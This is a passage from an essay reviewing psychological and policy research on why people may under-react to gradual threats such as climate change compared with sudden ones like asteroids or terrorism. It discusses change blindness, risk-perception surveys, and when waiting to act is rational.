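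Even a clear age gap does not show that anyone failed to notice a change. A fisher of 70 may have watched a stock collapse, while a fisher of 25 has only known it small, and both can describe what they saw accurately. The younger one lacks information that catch records could supply. Older people may also remember the past as better than it was, which most of these studies could not rule out.

The age gap is also hard to reconcile with a baseline of two to eight years. If everyone's idea of normal came from the last eight years, the two fishers would agree. The most likely explanation is that the studies measured different things. Survey respondents have to think back over decades, and many of them can. Posting about the weather takes no such effort, and people do it only when something catches their attention. So people may be able to recall a slow change when asked, yet rarely think of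 it unprompted.

A survey in two cities in southern Ghana fits this reading. According to *Awareness of Environmental Change, Climate Variability*, 79.5% of residents said that temperatures had been rising, and many named 1983 or 2013 as exceptionally hot. They may have learned some of this from the news, but they were clearly aware of the warming. In Miami, however, residents thought that Biscayne Bay was moderately healthy and had declined only slightly in ten years, while government reports described it as "at a tipping point" (*Public perception of an important urban estuary*). Older residents were more pessimistic. The bay's condition is harder to see than a city's heat, and some of the worst losses may have happened more than twenty years earlier, so residents may have been roughly right about the decade they were asked about.

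### Frozen or not frozen

None of this evidence isolates the effect of a change's speed. A cleaner test would vary only how sudden the same change looks, and a group of psychologists at Princeton came close to doing that.

The idea came from interviews Grace Liu did as an undergraduate with long-time residents of Princeton, New Jersey, about skating on Lake Carnegie, which used to freeze almost every winter. Liu told Grist, an environmental news site, that people had noticed they could skate less often but didn't necessarily connect this with climate change. The town's winters had warmed by about 4 °F (2.2 °C) since 1970.

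*Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025) reports a series of experiments with 799 people. In the main one, participants read about a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating. Half of them saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The other half saw a graph showing only whether the town's lake froze each winter. The researchers generated both datasets to have the same correlation with time. Everyone then rated how much climate change had affected the town.

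People who saw the lake graph rated the impact higher than people who saw the temperature graph, by 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 66% of the lake group gave a rating above the temperature group's average, compared with 50% if the graphs made no difference. SciCommBites' *Graphs that make the frog jump* gives the averages as 7.5 and 6.6 out of 10. With real data from five lakes, they were 7.8 and 6.7. The lake graph still had the stronger effect when the researchers added a trend line to the temperature graph, so the temperature group's lower ratings weren't simply due to missing the trend among the scattered points.

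The researchers thought that yes-or-no data make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose that winter temperatures vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and that a lake freezes when a winter is colder than a certain cut-off. If the average starts 1 °C below the cut-off, the lake freezes in 84% of years. This falls to 50% when the average reaches the cut-off, and to 16% after another degree of warming. The odds change smoothly, but a graph of the results shows mostly frozen winters at one end and mostly open water at the other, so people can easily imagine a dividing line between them.

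In a follow-up, the researchers asked 398 people whether they saw a point where the pattern shifted. Of those shown the lake graph, 73% said yes, compared with 56% of those shown the temperatures. The lake group also agreed more closely on the year. The data contained no such point, so the researchers call it an "illusion". In both groups, people who saw a shift rated the impact higher than those who did not.

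This is the most direct evidence that apparent suddenness matters, because the underlying trend was equally strong in both graphs. But the graphs also differed in subject. A frozen lake means skating and hockey, and the participants had just read about the town's winter traditions, whereas an average temperature means little to most people. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own account of the work, acknowledges that emotional connection and the lower mental effort of reading the lake graph could have contributed. The follow-up doesn't settle the matter either, since people who already thought the impact was large may have been readier to see a shift. A stricter experiment could keep the subject the same by showing everyone the same lake, with one group seeing the number of days of ice each winter and the other seeing only whether it froze.

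The experiment also measured perceived impact, not precaution. Participants did not have to give money, vote or accept a higher tax, and the researchers leave it to future work to test whether such graphs lead to action. A difference of about one point on a ten-point scale, measured moments after people saw a graph, could easily disappear before the next election. Yes-or-no graphs also discard information. A winter that just misses freezing looks the same as one that was 5 °C too warm. Jennifer Marlon, who studies climate communication at Yale, told Grist that such graphs can convey urgency but usually lose some of the complexity of the data.

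### Fading chimneys

Gilbert's refrigerator example is about the senses, and vision researchers have tested a similar claim. *Change blindness* is the failure to see a large change in a scene. Until 2000, researchers had produced it only by distracting people during the change, for example with a flash or a cut in a film. In *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000) showed that people can miss a change without being distracted if it happens slowly enough.

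They edited photographs so that an object, such as the chimney of a house, appeared or vanished, or so that something changed colour. One group watched each photograph dissolve into its edited version over 12 seconds. A second group saw the two versions separated by a blank screen lasting a quarter of a second. Both groups knew something would change and were searching for it. In a preliminary test, nine other people had seen the same changes happen instantly, with no blank screen in between.

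| What changed | Instant change | Change over 12 seconds | Instant change behind a blank screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object | 97% found | 64% found | 57% found |
| A colour | 92% found | 31% found | 41% found |

Even these figures slightly overstate how often observers noticed the changes, because people who saw only one version and guessed what might change were right 16% of the time for objects and 20% for colours. Larger changes were no easier to find than smaller ones.

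The first two columns support Gilbert, since people nearly always found a change that happened at once and often missed the same change when it was gradual. The last column complicates this, because an abrupt change was about as hard to find as a gradual one if people did not see the moment it happened. With 12 people in each group, the difference between abrupt changes they did not see happen and gradual ones was not statistically significant for objects and only just significant for colours. The flicker that an abrupt change produces seems to be what draws the eye, and a threat can be sudden without producing any visible signal, as when a bacterium acquires a resistance gene in an instant.

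*A novel semi automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli* notes that there are few studies of gradual change compared with the many on distraction. The basic result does hold for faces. Observers detected gradual changes of expression about a third as often as changes across an interruption.

A 12-second dissolve is a poor model of climate change, because nobody watches the climate continuously for forty years. One person in a pilot version of the colour experiment got around the problem by studying the photograph at the start, closing her eyes until the dissolve had finished, and comparing the result with what she remembered. Climate records similarly allow people to compare present conditions with earlier ones.

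### The penny jars

Other researchers asked whether people also fail to notice slow change in how others behave. The best-known answer comes from *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009), but that paper is now weak evidence.

Participants acted as auditors. In each of 16 rounds, they saw a photograph of a jar holding about $10 in pennies and an estimate of its contents, which they could approve or reject. Approving paid them 4% of the estimate. But there was a 10% chance of a check, and they lost $5 if it showed they had approved an estimate that was more than 10% off. Approving a $14 estimate therefore paid 56 cents, against an expected penalty of 50 cents, so auditors had a slight incentive to approve it.

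For half of the participants, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the rest, they rose by about 40 cents a round to the same $14. Over the last six rounds, when both groups saw identical estimates, people approved 52% of them after the gradual rise and 24% after the jump. In a second study, participants made their own estimates at the end. Those who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, compared with $10.23 for those who had seen the jump, which suggests that the slow inflation had partly changed what they believed.

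This would be useful evidence if it were reliable, because the final misconduct was the same in both groups and participants had to do something about it. But Max Bazerman later took part in a direct replication of one of the paper's studies, and it did not confirm the original result. In a February 2025 statement on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors report who handled the data in their joint papers, he writes that he no longer stands by the paper's claims. He also reports that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he never had access to the raw data.

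The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes a separate experiment in which people cheated at twice the rate when opportunities to cheat grew gradually. That experiment concerns how people talk themselves into misconduct, so it cannot replace the lost evidence on noticing misconduct by others.

### Growth that looks slower than it is

To take precautions in time, people need to notice that a threat is growing and estimate roughly how large it will become. They are bad at estimating this when growth compounds.

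In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue series of numbers and graphs that grew exponentially. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, a later paper from the same line of research, sums up the answers in a simple model. If the true series is $y = e^{bx}$, people continue it roughly as

$$y = \alpha\, e^{\beta b x}$$

where $\alpha$ is about 1 and $\beta$ is usually below 0.2. In other words, people used less than a fifth of the true exponent. For a quantity that doubles every year, the true increase over ten years is $2^{10}$, or 1,024-fold. Someone with a $\beta$ of 0.2 would expect $2^{2}$, or fourfold.

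Showing people more of the series did not help, as the paper's title indicates, but inverting it did. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* describes experiments in which people saw falling numbers instead of rising ones, just as one could report land per person instead of people per square kilometre. The errors shrank considerably, and about a quarter of the people who worked with numbers got the answer right. Unlike the penny-jar result, underestimation of exponential growth has been found in many settings. *Intuition and Exponential Growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) lists studies on plants, pollution, economic growth and personal finance, and mentions renewed interest during the Covid-19 pandemic.

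This bias applies only partly to gradual threats, because it causes the largest errors when growth is fast. Something that grows by 1% a year increases by about 10% over a decade, and a person with a $\beta$ of 0.2 would expect 2%, which is a modest error. People underestimate an epidemic that doubles every few days far more, and that is a sudden threat by most standards. The bias matters for gradual threats mainly when they start small and accelerate, but recent warming has been closer to linear.

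Dutt and Gonzalez (2011) describe a related mistake about quantities that accumulate, such as money in an account or carbon dioxide in the air. People tend to assume that the total follows the same path as the inflow. Suppose the world emits 10 units of carbon dioxide a year, and forests and oceans absorb 5. If emissions stay at 10, many people will expect the amount in the air to stay level too, but it will rise by 5 units every year. To stop the rise, emissions would have to fall by half. Dutt and Gonzalez argue that this mistake makes climate change look less serious than it is and encourages people to wait and see.

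### Attention and alarm

If gradual changes draw less attention, they may seem less dangerous for that reason alone. In *Attention Increases Environmental Risk Perception*, Mrkva, Cole and Van Boven (2020) tested whether merely paying attention to a risk makes it seem worse.

In their first experiment, 105 students saw pictures of ten environmental risks, such as deforestation and melting polar ice, one at a time. Each picture appeared ten times, for one second each time. The students pressed one key for a randomly chosen target risk and another for the rest, so they had to look out for the target but saw all ten risks for equally long. Afterwards they rated the target as more severe than the other risks (4.37 against 4.09 on a scale from 0 to 6) and as a higher priority for government spending. When asked which risk they would write to their representative in Congress about, 17% chose the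 target, while an average of 9% chose each of the others.

A second experiment, with 85 adults and equal numbers of targets and non-targets, found a similar difference in perceived severity. In two more experiments, a flash or a letter puzzle briefly drew people's eyes to one side of the screen, and they tended to pick the risk on that side as the more severe. The effects were small, at about 0.2 standard deviations in the first two experiments, and participants answered within minutes. The experiments support only the second half of the argument, that a threat seems worse when it gets more attention. They do not show that sudden threats get more attention, because all the risks were environmental and most were gradual. However, the choice of letter is one of the few measures in this literature that come close to measuring action.

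In other experiments, people sometimes reacted too much to change. In *Detecting Regime Shifts* (2005), Cade Massey and George Wu showed people a series of red and blue balls and asked how likely it was that the source had switched from a mostly red bin to a mostly blue one. Participants knew how often switches happened and what each bin contained. When switches were rare and the two bins had similar contents, people saw switches that had not happened. When switches were common and the bins were very different, people were too slow to conclude that one had occurred. In both cases, they paid too much attention to the latest balls and too little to how often switches happened and how much the bins differed.

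Yearly weather resembles the case in which people overreact, because each season is a noisy sign of a slowly changing climate. Moore and colleagues cite many studies in which people were more likely to say that the world is warming when it was unusually warm where they lived. That is an overreaction, since one warm week in Ohio is almost no evidence of how the planet is changing. The same habit would also lead people to miss the trend, because someone who judges the climate by recent weather will become alarmed in a hot year, relax in a cool one and never add up the change over forty years. The comparison is not exact, since Massey and Wu studied an abrupt switch between two bins rather than a slow drift from one to the other.

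Gilbert himself helped find a second kind of overreaction. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), David Levari, Gilbert and colleagues asked people whether each dot in a long series was blue or purple. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call some of the purple ones blue. Similarly, when threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they began to see harmless ones as unethical. Neither warning people about the effect nor paying them to be consistent prevented it.

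These participants became stricter as a problem shrank, so they stayed alarmed when there was less cause for it. Judging each case against recent ones can explain both this result and the boiling frog, though the two seem to contradict each other. If people compare today's cases with last month's, they will go on being alarmed by ever milder cases as a problem shrinks. When a problem grows, bad cases will start to look ordinary to them, as with the heat and cold that Twitter users stopped mentioning.

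## Are familiar and self-made hazards feared less than natural or foreign ones?

In surveys and experiments, people usually judge a harm to be worse when humans caused it than when nature did. This contradicts part of the popular claim that people fear an asteroid or a foreign attacker more than the hazards they live with and produce themselves. But people tolerate risks that they choose or that come with something they value, and many gradual threats come from activities of that kind.

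### Dread and the unknown

*Rating the Risks* describes a study from the late 1970s in which researchers in Oregon asked four groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. The groups were students, members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation), members of a community club called the Active Club, and professional risk experts. Participants gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so 200 meant 20 times as risky. The table shows some of the ranks, with 1 as the riskiest.

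| Hazard | League of Women Voters | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

People did not think a hazard was safe just because it was familiar. Few things were more familiar to Americans than cars and cigarettes, and all four groups put both in the top five. These people knew tobacco was dangerous, though Ornstein may have been right that it caused little alarm relative to the number of people it killed.

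The researchers found estimates of yearly deaths for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' ratings followed the deaths closely, while everyone else's followed them only moderately. Fear of rare disasters explains some of the difference. When participants estimated how many people each hazard would kill in a disastrous year, almost 40% gave answers for nuclear power that implied more than 10,000 deaths, and over a quarter implied at least 100,000. A US government study had estimated that the worst credible reactor accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had a chance of about 1 in 2 million a year. The public had some reason to doubt that figure, since it left out later deaths from cancer. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that official reviewers were "certain" the study had understated its uncertainty.

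Participants also rated every item on nine scales, such as how new the risk was, how well science understood it, and whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers. Many of the scales rose and fell together. People who face a risk voluntarily, for instance, usually seem to understand and control it too. The researchers therefore used factor analysis, a method that replaces many overlapping scales with a few underlying ones. Here two were enough:

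$$r_{ij} \approx a_j D_i + b_j U_i$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the average rating of hazard $i$ on scale $j$, measured from the scale's midpoint. $D_i$ and $U_i$ are the hazard's scores on the dread and unknown factors, and $a_j$ and $b_j$ measure how strongly the scale reflects each factor. A hazard scores high on dread if it seems catastrophic and likely to kill, and in later studies also if it seems uncontrollable. It scores high on the unknown factor if it seems new, poorly understood and slow to show its effects.

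Nuclear power was at or near the bad end of every scale, so it scored high on both factors. People understood cars well and dreaded them moderately. They dreaded X-rays little, even though X-rays involve radiation, as nuclear power does, and were less well understood than cars. Ratings of dread and deadliness, combined with people's own estimates of deaths, predicted the risk ratings of the students and League members almost perfectly. None of the nine scales predicted the experts' ratings.

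These are correlations, and the causation may partly run the other way, since someone who dislikes nuclear power may rate it badly on every scale. The studies also had no scale for how quickly a threat develops. The two closest of the nine scales have opposite implications for a gradual threat, because hazards with delayed harm seem more unknown, but hazards that kill people one at a time are less dreaded.

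Other evidence indicates that people underestimate hazards that kill one person at a time. Slovic and colleagues describe studies in which students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how many Americans died each year from 41 causes. They thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases, but diseases killed about 15 times as many. They also thought homicide killed about as many people as stroke, which killed 11 times as many. They most underestimated undramatic causes that many people survive.

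Guessing could explain some of this, since people who are unsure tend to give middling answers, which are too high for rare causes and too low for common ones. But their errors also matched news coverage. Two newspapers on opposite coasts ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. Among causes with the same true death toll, people gave higher estimates for those with more deaths reported in the newspapers, with partial correlations of 0.89 and 0.85 for the two papers. The coverage may have shaped what readers believed, or editors may have printed what readers already cared about.

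Popular accounts often explain such results by saying that people fear catastrophes more than chronic harm. *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, in Nieman Reports, for example, contrasts heart disease with a plane crash, which kills many people suddenly, violently and in one place. The two hazards differ in at least these three ways, so the comparison cannot show that suddenness causes the greater fear.

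### How frightening is an asteroid?

An asteroid impact ought to score very high on both dread and the unknown. The psychologists Slovic and Peterson surveyed 200 University of Oregon students about it shortly after Newsweek ran a cover story on impacts in November 1992. *The Impact Hazard* (Morrison, Chapman and Slovic, 1993) reports the results. Only about a quarter of the students had heard of the hazard before, so they all read seven pages of press articles before rating 24 hazards on 11 scales.

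The students rated asteroid impacts as extremely unknown, uncontrollable and catastrophic. Yet they ranked the risk to the American public only 14th out of 24, above floods, air travel and medical X-rays but below earthquakes and hurricanes. They modestly supported searching for asteroids, and many opposed putting weapons in space even to deflect one.

The most likely reason for the middling rank is that the danger seemed far off. Only 6% of the students thought a catastrophic impact would happen within 50 years, while 35% thought the next one was more than 1,000 years away. The majority were probably right about the next 50 years. Morrison and colleagues estimated that an impact large enough to kill over a quarter of humanity happens about once in 500,000 years, or a 1 in 10,000 chance over 50 years.

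The students made a different mistake about time, treating an average interval as a schedule. After reading that such an impact can be expected every 300,000 to 1,000,000 years, 38% agreed that no such asteroid would appear for thousands of years. But a random event with an average interval of 500,000 years is as likely next year as in any other year. Morrison and colleagues had seen many fellow scientists make the same mistake.

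Whether 14th place was too high or too low depends on the estimate of deaths. In 1993 the scientists thought impacts killed a few thousand people a year on average, which made them a greater danger to the average American than floods or earthquakes. On that estimate, the students should have ranked impacts higher. The later estimate of 91 deaths a year worldwide implies fewer than five American deaths a year, while floods killed an average of 142 Americans a year from 1966 to 1989. The students would then have been wrong to put impacts above floods.

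A much larger survey by Melamed, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Popular Impact*, found moderate support for precaution. They surveyed 2,997 people in the United States and Britain in February 2023 and included 2,971 in the main analysis. More than half thought the chance of an asteroid disaster in their lifetime was 1% or more. That is too high even for an impact by an object 140 m wide, which has a chance of about 1 in 155.

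About 35% of respondents wanted more funding for defence against asteroids, 12% wanted less, and 53% wanted no change. Those who thought a disaster was more likely tended to want more funding. On average, people gave asteroids about 10.5% of an imaginary budget for disasters, but such shares depend heavily on how many other disasters the question lists and how it describes them.

The respondents were also willing to act before a threat was certain. In an experiment within the survey, they rated their approval of hypothetical asteroid-deflection missions on a five-point scale. Missions launched late, when astronomers would know more about whether the asteroid would hit, scored 0.59 points lower than missions launched early. An early launch needs a smaller push but is more likely to waste money on an asteroid that would have missed.

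Two older American polls, which Melamed and colleagues discuss, also suggest that people can support precaution without being very afraid. In a 2018 Pew poll, about two-thirds of respondents called asteroid monitoring a top priority for NASA, and slightly more said the same of climate monitoring. In another survey from about the same time, respondents ranked an asteroid impact as the second least likely of 100 possible threats. The Pew result counts against the claim that gradual threats receive less precaution, because climate and asteroid monitoring received nearly equal support. But respondents were choosing between uses of a space agency, and they would have to give up very little for telescopes and satellites.

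### Worse when people did it

Four experiments in *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards* (Siegrist and Sütterlin, 2014) suggest that people react more negatively to harm caused by humans, such as an oil spill, than to the same harm caused by nature, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts. Participants judged the same outcome, such as a given number of dead birds, more negatively when humans had caused it. They also judged nuclear power more harshly than solar power after reading identical information about the risks. Siegrist and Sütterlin attribute this difference to participants' existing feelings about each technology, which influenced how they interpreted the new information.

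In another study, 185 people, mostly American students, compared ten pairs of misfortunes with equally severe outcomes, one with a mainly natural cause and the other with a mainly artificial one. For example, they compared a severe rash from poison ivy with one from formaldehyde, and a burn from lightning with one from a fallen power line. In nine pairs, more people considered the artificial version more dangerous, and in seven, more people considered it worse. Across all ten pairs, 97 participants showed a statistically significant preference for the natural versions, and none did for the artificial ones.

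Participants may have had trouble treating the harms as equally severe. Someone comparing a leg broken on a hike with one broken in a car crash, for example, may think of how often crashes kill. Seeing both versions side by side also makes the difference in cause obvious, whereas people usually hear of one disaster at a time. Participants also didn't have to pay for protection.

Donations after a disaster can show the opposite pattern. The Association for Psychological Science's *Donate to Help?* describes research by Hanna Zagefka of Royal Holloway, University of London, and her colleagues. People were less willing to donate to victims if humans had caused the disaster, for instance because corrupt officials had built weak dams, than if a storm had. This research concerns relief rather than precaution. People may be angrier about a human-caused disaster and still think somebody else should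 pay.

New technologies can also cause alarm before they have harmed anyone. In the 1970s, biologists working on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, publicly raised the remote possibility that their experiments could create dangerous microbes. People praised them at first, but the debate grew heated, and the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity. According to Slovic and colleagues, leaders in the field soon regretted bringing it up. The hazard was self-made in the sense that humans created it, but most of the people who worried about it had no part in making it.

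### Risks that people choose or profit from

In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the benefits of various activities with the deaths per hour that people spent on them. He assumed that society had settled on an acceptable level of risk by trial and error. He concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones with similar benefits. He also estimated that the acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could be about eight times as dangerous and still be acceptable.

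There is little reason to trust the exact numbers. People may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or can't change it, in which case its death rate is weak evidence of what they find acceptable. Starr's assumption also rules out the possibility that society neglects any long-standing danger, which is the question here. But the general idea that people tolerate more risk when they choose it and gain from it has held up better.

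An activity's benefits seem to affect how risky people think it is, as well as how willingly they accept the risk. Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic reported in 1994 that people who thought an activity was highly beneficial tended to think its risks were low. One might expect riskier activities to be more beneficial, because dangerous ones that bring no benefit tend to disappear. Alhakami and Slovic attributed the pattern to people's general like or dislike of the activity. In 2000 Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested this by giving people information about benefits only. Those who read that a technology such as nuclear power was very beneficial often rated its risks as lower, although they had learned nothing new about the risks.

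Medicine is the clearest example. Morrison and colleagues note that people tend to see pesticides and food additives as risky and of little use, but prescription drugs, vaccines and antibiotics as useful and safe, partly because they trust doctors more than industry. If an antibiotic's benefits make it seem safe, they may also make people less worried about resistance. None of these studies tested that directly, however, and a patient could consider a pill safe to swallow but still worry that widespread use makes bacteria resistant.

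### Two kinds of self-made hazard

These results suggest that "self-made" covers two kinds of hazard with nearly opposite effects on fear. Both are human-made, but they differ in who causes the harm and who benefits. A chemical company that poisons a river harms people who did not agree to the risk and gain little from it. Drivers who pollute the air are partly harming themselves, and they drive because they need to get to work.

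The comparison of nuclear power with X-rays fits this division. Both expose people to radiation that somebody else controls, but patients value X-rays and trust their doctors, while people in these surveys saw little benefit in nuclear power. Perceived benefit matters more here than actual benefit, since reactors also supply useful electricity.

In one of the ten pairs of misfortunes, participants compared cancer from smoking with cancer from inherited genes. More of them considered smoking the more dangerous cause, as they did with most of the artificial causes. But more also found the genetic cancer scarier, worse and more outrageous, which reversed the usual pattern, probably because smokers bring the harm on themselves. A single pair is weak evidence, though, and most participants who had a preference would still rather have had the genetic cancer.

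Cars fit this pattern less well, because people value driving and mostly choose to do it, yet they ranked it among the riskiest activities. So valuing a hazard does not always make it look safe. It may instead make people willing to live with a danger they recognise, which would explain why drivers can rate cars as high-risk and still oppose lower speed limits.

*Taking Responsibility* reports that people who accept more responsibility for creating a risk may be more willing to help manage it, particularly if they think the risk is large. If so, how much precaution people take against a threat such as climate change could depend on whether they blame an oil company, blame their own commute or deny that humans are responsible.

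Researchers could test this directly by describing the same number of deaths from air pollution to three groups. They would tell one group that the smoke came from a badly run foreign factory, another that it came from their own town's heating, and the third that it came from a wildfire. If the division is right, the factory should cause the most alarm and the heating the least. Adding a local factory would show whether foreign origin matters in itself. Terrorism, the usual example, cannot show this because terrorists also intend to kill.

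### Gilbert's four features

Of Gilbert's four features (intentional, immoral, imminent and instantaneous), some have better evidence behind them than others.

Intention probably increases alarm but is not necessary for it. Nobody intends a reactor accident, yet two groups ranked nuclear power first. In nine of the ten pairs of misfortunes, another 91 people held somebody more responsible for the artificial version than for the natural one. This could explain why people preferred the natural versions, but a preference remained after the researchers adjusted for responsibility and outrage. That adjustment is rough because there were only ten pairs to compare.

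The evidence on immorality is similar. The artificial version caused more outrage in seven of the ten pairs, and people tended to prefer the natural version more strongly in the pairs with more outrage. But the correlation was only 0.42, which could easily arise by chance with ten pairs. Ozone depletion is a counterexample from policy, since Sunstein attributes public concern about it to fear of skin cancer rather than moral anger.

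The asteroid surveys offer better support for imminence. Students who considered an impact catastrophic, uncontrollable and poorly understood still ranked it in the middle, and distance in time is the most obvious reason. Its natural origin could not have been the only reason, because they ranked earthquakes and hurricanes higher. But imminence can refer to the accident or to the deaths it causes, and a reactor could fail tomorrow and cause cancers twenty years later. People feared nuclear power even though they rated its harm as delayed, so the chance that something will go wrong soon may matter more than how soon people will die. Climate change is harder to classify, because it has already begun but most of its damage is still to come.

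Gilbert's remaining feature, abruptness, is closest to the claim about gradual threats, but these surveys support it least. Smoking kills over decades and ranked near the top. Floods and plane crashes are sudden, and the Oregon students ranked both below an asteroid impact. So suddenness is neither necessary nor sufficient for people to rate a risk as high. It could still help a danger attract attention, as the experiments on noticing change suggest. The surveys might not detect this effect, because asking people about smoking already draws their attention to it.

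Smoking also shows a limit of using such ratings to test Gilbert's theory. People rate smoking as very risky, even though it has none of his four features. Gilbert could reply that he was explaining which threats make people demand action, and that someone can rate a risk as high without feeling any urgency. This reply is fair, but it also means that the surveys cannot provide much support for the theory.

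### Terrorism and climate change

Terrorism is Gilbert's best example because it has all four features. It also seems to be the threat where emotion is most likely to make people overlook probability. Sunstein (2003) argues in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* that people feeling a strong emotion focus on how bad an outcome would be and largely ignore how likely it is. Terrorists exploit this, since a few attacks can frighten millions of people.

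In an experiment that illustrates the effect, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students how much they would pay to avoid a possible electric shock or a possible loss of $20.

| Chance of the bad outcome | Typical payment to avoid the shock | Typical payment to avoid losing $20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $7 | $1 |
| 99% | $10 | $18 |

The probability was 99 times higher in the second row, but the students would pay only 1.4 times as much to avoid the shock, compared with 18 times as much to avoid losing the money. If a terrorist attack resembles the shock and a slightly hotter decade resembles the lost money, people will overpay to prevent a very unlikely attack. But harm from climate change is likely, so neglecting probability does not explain why people would pay too little to prevent it. A weak emotional response or a belief that the harm will fall on others could explain it.

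In his 2007 comparison of the two threats, Sunstein argued that Americans would support costly climate policies only if the costs looked acceptably low or if new information, perhaps including a dramatic incident, showed that Americans themselves would benefit fairly soon. The later growth in climate finance fits the first condition, since much of the money went to projects that investors expected to be profitable. The growth fits Gilbert's theory less well, because warming did not become intentional or sudden in the meantime.

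The comparison of the Iraq War with the Kyoto Protocol is weak evidence for either account. Governments go to war for several reasons, so only part of the war's cost could count as precaution against terrorism. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the threats' features from the effect of 9/11. Terrorism was just as intentional and immoral in 2000 as in 2002, but the American response was far larger after the attacks.

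### Why the same threat divides people

Gilbert's theory is about the human brain, which is much the same everywhere, so it can't easily explain why concern about a single threat varies so much. In a 2022 Pew poll, 78% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans called climate change a major threat to the United States, though both groups faced the same gradual warming.

Asteroids divide liberals and conservatives far less than climate change does. In the survey by Melamed and colleagues, support for funding, on a five-point scale, was only 0.025 points lower for each step towards the conservative end of a five-point political scale, or 0.1 points lower for a very conservative respondent than for an otherwise similar very liberal one. This estimate adjusts for how highly people ranked space as a national priority, which may hide some of the political difference, but the contrast is still striking.

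Dan Kahan and colleagues surveyed 1,540 American adults and reported in 2012 that those who knew more science and were better with numbers were no more worried about climate change on average, but were more divided. Greater knowledge of science went with more worry among people with egalitarian values and less among people who favoured free markets and traditional authority. This is evidence against the idea that people neglect climate change mainly because the brain cannot grasp slow change, since one would then expect knowledge to push both groups in the same direction.

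Sunstein (2006), in *The Availability Heuristic, Intuitive Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Climate Change*, offers an explanation that allows for more of these differences. People judge a risk partly by how easily examples come to mind, and the examples they hear about depend on whom they talk to and what they already believe. They also weigh what precautions would cost them, and a coal-mining town has more to lose from a carbon tax than a city that runs on hydropower. The weakness of this account is that it can fit almost any pattern of concern unless researchers measure the available examples, social influences, prior beliefs and costs beforehand.

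The objection doesn't rule out a weaker version of Gilbert's theory. The brain could make everyone somewhat less alarmed by gradual threats, while politics and income account for the differences between people. Similarly, a shared taste for sugar explains why people in general eat too much of it, even though some eat none. But the brain's effect would have to be weak enough for 78% of Democrats to overcome it, at least in how concerned they are.

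## Would a fully rational society also do less about a slow threat?

Even people with no psychological bias might spend less this year on a slow threat than on a sudden one with the same expected loss. They would have some good reasons, because time lets a society learn, adapt and find cheaper remedies. But a slow, self-made threat also creates a free-rider problem. A country that burns less coal bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone else, so countries acting in their own interest can cause a disaster they all wanted to avoid.

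### When waiting makes sense

The asteroid 2024 YR4 shows the value of learning more before acting. Governments could have started building a spacecraft to deflect it as soon as astronomers issued their warning. Instead, astronomers kept observing it and soon all but ruled out an impact with Earth. Waiting had very little downside because the possible impact was almost eight years away.

Slow threats also give people time to adapt. If the sea rises by half a metre over a century, many owners will have to replace worn-out buildings anyway, and they can put the new ones further inland. A flood that raises the water by half a metre in ten minutes gives them no time to move. So a slow hazard may do less damage than a sudden one of the same size.

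Remedies can become cheaper too, as solar power did. But solar panels became cheaper partly because manufacturers learned from making and selling so many. If every country had waited for the price to fall, it would have fallen more slowly.

These advantages disappear if a society runs out of time. Waiting for a danger to become clear is reasonable only if

$$T > R + P$$

where $T$ is the time left before the harm, $R$ is the time it will take to recognise the danger, and $P$ is the time it will then take to prepare. (The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses preparation time in a similar argument about AI.) $R$ includes the years people spend arguing about the evidence as well as the years scientists spend collecting it.

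In the invented cases below, the harm is always 40 years away.

| Case | Time to recognise | Time to prepare | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence, quick remedy | 10 years | 5 years | 25 years |
| Clear evidence, slow remedy | 10 years | 35 years | 5 years too late |
| Noisy evidence, fairly quick remedy | 30 years | 15 years | 5 years too late |

A slow threat usually has a larger $T$, but it can have a larger $R$ as well, because yearly swings hide a small trend.

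In a fishery model by Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009), either shoreline building or too much angling could push the ecosystem into an abrupt, lasting change. Managers can cut angling quickly, so they could sometimes avert the change even after it was under way. Shoreline habitat recovers slowly, so restoration had to start at least 45 years before the change would have begun (Environmental Research Web, 2009). Statistical warning signs, such as growing variability, increased sharply only once the change had started, which was often too late. The 45 years apply only to this model, but power stations and cities also last for decades, so climate policy is more like the shoreline case than the angling case.

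People rarely know $T$, and a comfortable average can hide a serious risk of being late. Suppose a danger has an even chance of being real, and a society can prevent it by paying 100 now. Alternatively, the society can wait ten years to find out. If the danger is real, it can then pay 60 for a cheaper remedy that takes another 15 years. Suppose too that the harm, if real, is equally likely to arrive at any time between 20 and 60 years from now. On average there are 40 years to do something that takes 25, but in one-eighth of cases the harm arrives before year 25. If being late means losing 1,000, the expected cost of waiting is

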